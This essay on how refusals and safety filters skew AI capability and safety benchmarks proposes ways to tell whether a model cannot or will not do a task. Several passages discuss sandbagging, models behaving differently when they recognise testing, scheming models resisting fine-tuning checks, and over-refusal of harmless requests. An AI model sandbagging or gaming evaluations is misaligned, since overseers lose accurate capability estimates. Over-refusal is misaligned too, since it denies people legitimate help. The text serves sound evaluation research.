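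CAISI's finding that the strongest US models are more capable than GLM-5.2 is more secure. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten of the benchmark's tasks. Any refusals by the US models could only have lowered their scores, so, random variation aside, their true lead is at least as large as the measured one. Claude Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every ExploitBench attempt, so with its filters on it would probably have ranked below GLM-5.2.

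The same reasoning applies to a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. Refusals can't explain this gap, because the evaluators disabled the US models' filters and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

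### Refusals in composite indices

An index that averages many benchmarks dilutes the effect of refusals on any one of them. When Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5, for example, a fallback model answered about 8% of the tasks. If the fallback model did 10 points worse on those tasks than Fable 5 would have done, the index understated Fable 5 by 0.8 points. Counting the blocked tasks as failures could have lowered its score by up to 8 points. On a single test, the same choice moved Fable 5 from second to 94th in Vals AI's ranking. Both methods make a heavily filtered model's lead over older and open-weight models look smaller.

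In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI used an earlier version of this index to estimate that open models trailed closed ones by four months. On METR's tasks, the gap was up to eight months. Refusals by closed models could have narrowed the gap on the index, but the index then tested mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning, which models rarely have reason to refuse. UK AISI suggests two more likely causes: the developers of open models may have put more effort into well-known benchmarks, or their models may have struggled more with long tasks.

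Other composite measures rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which a model of ability *θ* completes a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

Artificial Analysis uses item response theory in its Progress Index to compare models released years apart. This method puts the models on a common scale but doesn't by itself correct for refusals, because a refusal scored as a failure still lowers the model's estimated ability.

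Refusals can greatly lower a strong model's score. On CAISI's charts, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. On a test whose tasks are all equally hard, a model that could do 50% of the tasks but refuses 5% at random would lose about 17 points. A model that could do 99% would lose about 320 points with the same refusal rate, because its odds of success would fall from 99 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Including harder tests in the same index would reduce the loss, but a few refusals on easy tasks can still make a leading model look much less able.

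The research institute Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, but a search found no explanation of how it scores refusals or which safeguards were on during testing. If the index counts refusals as failures, it would also understate the lead of models that refuse more. Progress over time would look too slow if refusals had become more common, and too fast if they had become rarer.

### Ranking models by how they refuse

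The refusals that lower a model's capability score can raise its safety score. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* compares models on both measures, based on an evaluation of GLM-5.2. If an evaluator tested closed models with their filters on in both tests, the same refusals would make those models look less capable and safer.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless requests about the same type of harm. The index combines versions of four public tests, including FORTRESS, CyberSecEval and OR-Bench, with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. At launch, it covered 56 models. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as threats to child safety, and leaves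 out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as political bias.

The score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the first. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 95%. With equal weights, both score 87.5%. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much, the first model scores 90% and the second 85%. A reader who cares more about over-refusal could reasonably prefer the second.

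Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself without safety filters, to simulate what a motivated actor could do with each model. The setup suits that purpose because someone who downloads a model doesn't have to add a filter. But that person could also remove the model's trained refusals, so the index may make open-weight models look safer than they are against a determined attacker. CAISI set up its safeguard tests in much the same way and notes that they measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts.

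The setup also makes it harder to tell which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. Artificial Analysis therefore separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, but this doesn't show how the model would have handled the requests the API blocked. If an API blocks 60% of harmful requests and the model declines another 30%, the product refuses 90%, but the model alone might have refused anywhere from 30% to 90%. An open-weight model that refuses 50% without a filter could therefore be stricter or more lenient than the model behind the API.

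A single refusal rate can be misleading even for one model. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, but it attempted all ten exploit-development tasks, which had no such framing.

### Refusal strictness as a separate dimension

The best evidence on what safety scores have in common comes from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They ran eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items on up to 192 models. Five of the benchmarks mainly reward refusing harmful requests, and the other three test over-refusal, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context.

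For each benchmark, the researchers estimated every model's ability with a version of item response theory that lets some items separate strong and weak models more sharply than others. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that explain why scores rise and fall together. This step used the 134 models with a valid score on every item.

One dimension explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The researchers named these three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench's harder prompts, where a model scores well by answering harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more harmless ones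 too.

Refusing more requests of all kinds can raise a model's unweighted average on the eight benchmarks. If a model refused 10 percentage points more of every kind of request, it would gain 10 points on each of the five harmful-request tests and lose 10 on the over-refusal test. If the other two scores did not change, its average would rise by 5 points, even though it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats safety benchmarks as tests of different kinds of harm rather than of one underlying ability.

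Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so an evaluator can't guess how often a model refuses from how truthful it is. The study did not include general capability tests, so it doesn't show whether stricter models are more or less capable.

The three dimensions are also uncertain. One statistical check supported only two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. The contextual-harm dimension rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks the study scored by matching phrases, so some of what they share may come from the scoring method. The researchers also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, so the measured strictness may include the effects of filters.

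Their method could help evaluators notice when a model's refusal behavior changes between two tests. In one experiment, they told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction covered every request, a check for unlikely patterns of answers caught only 35% of the runs, because a model that is cautious about everything looks like any other strict model. Comparing the model's results on a 40-item test with its earlier results caught 84%. An evaluator who repeats a similar short test each time a model appears in a trend could detect many changes in strictness before mistaking them for changes in capability. The method might miss a model trained to evade it.

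### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most direct remedy is to compare models only on the items that all of them answered. If A and B refuse items independently, about 69% of the test remains, and A leads by 80% to 62%. But the shared set shrinks as more models are added. If five models each refuse a different random 20%, only about a third of the items are left, and a model that refuses everything, as Fable 5 did on Cybench, leaves none. The remaining items are also likely to be the least sensitive ones, so the ranking may not hold for the most dangerous tasks. When scores are tracked over time, each new model that refuses many items changes the shared set and therefore the scores of all the older models.

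Item response theory can use more of the data by adjusting for the difficulty of the items each model answered. Suppose other models get 60% right on the items that A answered and 40% on those it refused. If A got 80% of its answered items right, the formula predicts that it would get about 64% of the refused ones right, for a total of 75%. This estimate assumes that the items within each group are equally hard and that A isn't unusually weak in the subjects it refuses. The evaluator must leave out the other models' refusals when estimating difficulty, because counting them as failures would make the items look too hard and A's estimated total too low. CAISI used item response theory to estimate V4-Pro's score on a hacking benchmark from a subset of its tasks.

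Lower and upper bounds need no assumption about the refused items, but they often don't rank the models. The bounds for A and B overlap, even though A is far more capable. Bounds are narrow for models that refuse little, so they work best where refusals are already a small problem.

Switching safeguards off for every model comes closest to comparing capability, but the evaluator needs each developer's help, and one developer may remove only its filters while another supplies a helpful-only model. The second model could then rank higher just because it refuses less. Evaluators can make open-weight models comparable by removing the refusals themselves, but this may damage the models. Evaluators studying a long trend may also be unable to retest older closed models that are no longer available.

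Printing refusal rates beside scores is the easiest remedy to apply to an existing leaderboard. It leaves a misleading ranking in place, and readers may look only at that. The rates are also only as accurate as the method for detecting refusals, and they miss partial compliance. But with a refusal rate of 30% printed beside A's score of 56%, a reader can work out that A might be able to score up to 86%, and that its place below B is not evidence that it is less capable.

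## Deciding whether a model cannot or will not

A developer deciding how to protect a model has to judge whether its capabilities pass a threshold. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer will want to conclude that it lacks the capability. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), such an argument is meant to prove that a model could not carry out a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were then relying mainly on inability arguments.

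### From "it did not" to "it cannot"

The inference has three premises:

- A model that has the capability succeeds reliably when it tries.
- This model tried.
- This model did not succeed.

If all three premises are true, the model lacks the capability. The premise about reliable success just states what it means to have a capability, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account that defines the term similarly. A low score shows only that the model did not succeed. We need separate evidence that it tried, and refusals are evidence that it did not. A high score doesn't have this problem, because a model that solves hard problems must have attempted them.

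How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present and robustly present. A model that scores 45% on a test with open-ended answers clearly has part of the capability, so the remaining question is how much. The same work describes a stricter view, in which a model has a capability if any part of its internal computation can perform the task, even if that part is never active. On that view, failing a test could never show that a capability is absent. A developer choosing safeguards can ask more narrowly what someone could realistically get the model to do.

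*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out a standard inability argument meant to account for models that can do a task but will not. Testers first identify ways an unrestricted model could cause a catastrophe. They then design substitute tasks that the model would have to be able to do to cause a catastrophe in any of those ways. Finally, they argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability on the substitute tasks. If a released product refuses a quarter of the questions in a test, the test does not meet this last condition.

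### A decision procedure

An evaluator with a low score can work through these steps in order:

1. Read the transcripts of the failures.
2. Count the refusals and the partial answers.
3. Compute the lower and upper bounds on capability. If the lower bound reaches the threshold, the model has the capability. If the upper bound falls short of it, go to step 6.
4. If the threshold lies between the bounds, test a version without safeguards.
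5. Check that version on harmless questions.
6. Look for sandbagging.
7. Conclude that the model falls short of the threshold, or report the question as open.

Suppose a test has 400 open-ended questions, and a developer has decided to add stronger safeguards if a model can answer 60% of them. The released model gets 180 right (45%) and refuses 100 (25%). It would have scored 70% if it could have answered all the questions it refused, so the 45% score doesn't rule out the capability. If the developer drops the refusals, the model scores 180 out of 300, or 60%. The developer would therefore add the safeguards if it excluded refusals, but not if it counted them as wrong answers.

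The evaluator reads the 120 wrong answers and finds that 20 are vague or incomplete but contain no errors. The model may have been withholding something in those 20, so the upper bound rises to 75%. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that independent reviewers also see the transcripts and a record of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance. If the model had refused only 5% of the questions, the upper bound would have been 55% even with the vague answers included, and the evaluator could have gone straight to looking for sandbagging.

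The developer supplies a helpful-only version and switches off the filters. This version gets 200 questions right, refuses 4 and gives vague answers to another 4, so its capability lies between 50% and 52%. It gets 180 of the 300 questions that the released model answered, the same number as before, but only 20 of the 100 that the released model refused. This drop from 60% to 20% could mean that the refused questions are much harder, or that the helpful-only version is withholding correct answers on the most dangerous material.

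Harmless questions help separate these explanations and show whether the helpful-only version has lost ability, as such versions sometimes do. For each original question, the evaluator writes a harmless counterpart that requires the same skills and is about as hard. The released model gets 52% of the counterparts right and the helpful-only version 51%. Both get about a fifth of the 100 counterparts to the refused questions right, which suggests that those questions are simply hard. Adding the one-point gap to the upper bound gives 53%, and a sampling margin of about 5 points brings it to 58%, still below the threshold. If the helpful-only version had scored 40% on the harmless questions, the 12-point gap would have raised the upper bound to 64% before any sampling margin, and the evaluator could not have concluded that the released model was below the threshold.

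To look for sandbagging, the evaluator can fine-tune the helpful-only version on a small number of correct answers to similar questions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* argues that a scheming model could not resist this training unless its capabilities had jumped suddenly. If the score rises only from 50% to 51%, the model probably wasn't hiding much ability. If it jumps to 68% after a few dozen examples, the model was very likely holding back, since so few examples could hardly have taught it that much. A much larger training set would make this check unreliable by increasing the model's actual ability.

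Some doubt remains even after a clean result. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case that rests partly on a model's inability to act stealthily and partly on human controls. The paper lists as unresolved the objection that a model might recognize test conditions and change its behavior, and rates it as serious for the inability argument but irrelevant to the controls. A developer who can't determine whether a model can do something can therefore still argue for safety on other grounds, such as monitoring.

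In the invented case, the developer can conclude that the model falls short of 60% on this test, assuming the harmless counterparts are a fair match and the fine-tuning removed any sandbagging. The conclusion doesn't apply to the same model with better tools, more memory or a different harness, any of which might raise its score.

An outside evaluator with access only to the commercial product could report only that the capability lies between 45% and 75%. A jailbreak that produced a score above 60% might settle the question, but a lower score would not. If the question stays open, the cautious choice is to protect the model as if it had the capability until someone can test it properly.

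### A negative result from a biology laboratory

The same questions apply to studies that test people using a model instead of the model alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

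One of the organizers, writing for METR (2026), says that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Whether the lower estimates are justified depends partly on whether the models were willing to help.

Hong and colleagues state that the models in their trial ran without safety classifiers, but they don't report how often the models refused or whether the models still had their refusal training. The trial therefore only partly meets the step that calls for a version without safeguards.

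Refusals were probably uncommon in the trial. The participants worked with low-risk materials, including a virus that doesn't cause disease. Models sometimes refuse harmless work too, and LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that newer models refused routine biology tasks more often than tasks written to test misuse, apparently because the routine ones contained words like "pathogen". Most of those refusals, however, came from filters, which were switched off in the trial. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which would be surprising if the models had often declined to help. A refusal also matters less in a trial than on a benchmark, because a participant can reword the question, try another company's model or search the web.

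The transcripts also contain some real failures. When participants were assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that this was the only one of the five tasks in which the group with models did worse than the group without them (16% succeeded, against 18%). Because the task was harmless and the models attempted it, the wrong sequences count as evidence against their capability at the time.

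However, according to the METR post, results like the trial's depend on how well people use a model as well as on what it can do at its best. In this trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although the models could have used photographs to help diagnose problems. In a separate study, Scale AI found that the best model working alone often did better than novices using models. A trial of novices can therefore understate what the models know, even if the models never refuse.

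Chance is an even bigger problem. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favor of the internet group to 6.9 points in favor of the group with models. An increase of 6.9 points would have doubled the internet group's completion rate. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of participants to succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

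| Claim about the mid-2025 models | What the trial supports |
|---|---|
| They raised novices' completion rate by 20 points or more | Strong evidence against it |
| They made no difference to novices | Not shown, since the completion rate could have doubled |
| They helped novices with individual steps | Some evidence for it, strongest in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) |
| They lacked the knowledge to help a skilled user | Not shown, since the trial tested only novices |
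| Public versions with filters would have helped novices more | Unlikely, since filters can only block answers |

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since. Others who cite the trial can leave out these conditions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from a Washington research institute, says the trial found no significant effect on completing several stages. It gives the date of the models but not the width of the interval or the fact that the filters were off, so a reader could easily assume that the safeguards explained the result.

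The organizers recorded the participants' conversations with the models, so they could still fill part of the gap by counting the refusals and partial answers for each task. These counts would show whether any of the failures came from the models' unwillingness to help. Giving the same models the DNA assembly problems directly would help show how much the participants' lack of skill mattered.

### The case for reporting results with and without safeguards

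The paper on the trial gives no figures for refusals, so readers have to guess at their effect. Bowen and colleagues, who argued in March 2025 for testing models both with and without safeguards, want developers to publish both results. They argue that the two results together support decisions that neither would support alone. If a model is dangerous without safeguards but refuses reliably with them, the developer can offer it through a restricted service but has to guard the weights. If a dangerous model refuses unreliably, the developer should fix the safeguards before releasing it at all.

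They found few reports that gave both. OpenAI's report on o1 came closest, with detailed results for each version. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but didn't say how often those refused, while Google published results only for models with safeguards. Meta said it ran some of its cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing.

Their case study compared o1, GPT-4o and two other models from that time on WMDP's chemistry questions. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured compliance on the 39 rewritten requests that a safety classifier judged unsafe. The last column gives their interpretation under an illustrative limit of 60% accuracy.

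| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Offer it through an API and protect the weights |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | Strengthen safeguards before any deployment |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights |

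If the limit were 80%, all four models would be acceptable, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would matter mainly as a warning about its successors.

The reading of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results shows how easily a model's failure to do something can be mistaken for inability. Bowen and colleagues describe the multiple-choice scores as lower bounds on what the models could do without safeguards, so a score of 55% can't show that a model is incapable of reaching 60%. Refusals add little doubt here, but better prompting or fine-tuning might have raised the score. With about 400 questions, chance alone could also account for a difference of nearly 5 points. The compliance rates are even less certain. If o1 answered 5 of the 39 requests, its true rate could be from about 6% to 27%, a range that includes the 20% compliance limit used in the researchers' later summary.

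One objection to reporting both results is the unnecessary cost. A developer needs only one convincing argument that a model is safe, either that it lacks the capability or that its safeguards work, and can stop testing once it has one. Bowen and colleagues reply that the other result still helps the developer plan. Strong refusals in a harmless model suggest that the same safeguards may work in a more capable one, and knowing a model's abilities helps the developer judge how bad a failure of the safeguards would be. This reply is convincing for automated tests, which cost little to repeat on a second version, but weaker for human trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post. Most of the costs of such trials are fixed, but comparing two versions of a model would require another group of about 75 people.

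Another objection is that a developer may have no suitable version of the model from before safeguards were added. Bowen and colleagues accept this and say the developer should then make a helpful-only model for the purpose. They add that this model should be at least as capable as the released one on subjects where neither refuses. A developer can check this with harmless questions and should publish the result.

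Bowen and colleagues also concede that their proposal mainly addresses misuse by people. If a model deliberately underperforms, it may do so with or without safeguards, in which case a low score without them would add no reassurance to a low score with them.

The remaining objection is that the tests and their results could be dangerous. A helpful-only model is a valuable target for thieves, and an attacker could use detailed scores to choose which models are worth breaking. Bowen and colleagues suggest strict limits on who can use the helpful-only version. They would also let developers publish only whether a model crossed a threshold, while giving the full methods and results to government institutes, which would write public summaries.

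This compromise protects sensitive details, but if a developer says only that a model fell below a threshold, readers can't tell whether it failed or refused. In the invented case, the released model scored 45% and the helpful-only version scored 50%, so the statement would have been true of both. Only the second result, together with the checks behind it, supports the conclusion that the model can't reach 60%. A developer can make the statement much more informative, without giving an attacker much help, by adding which version it tested, how often that version refused, and how it did on harmless questions.
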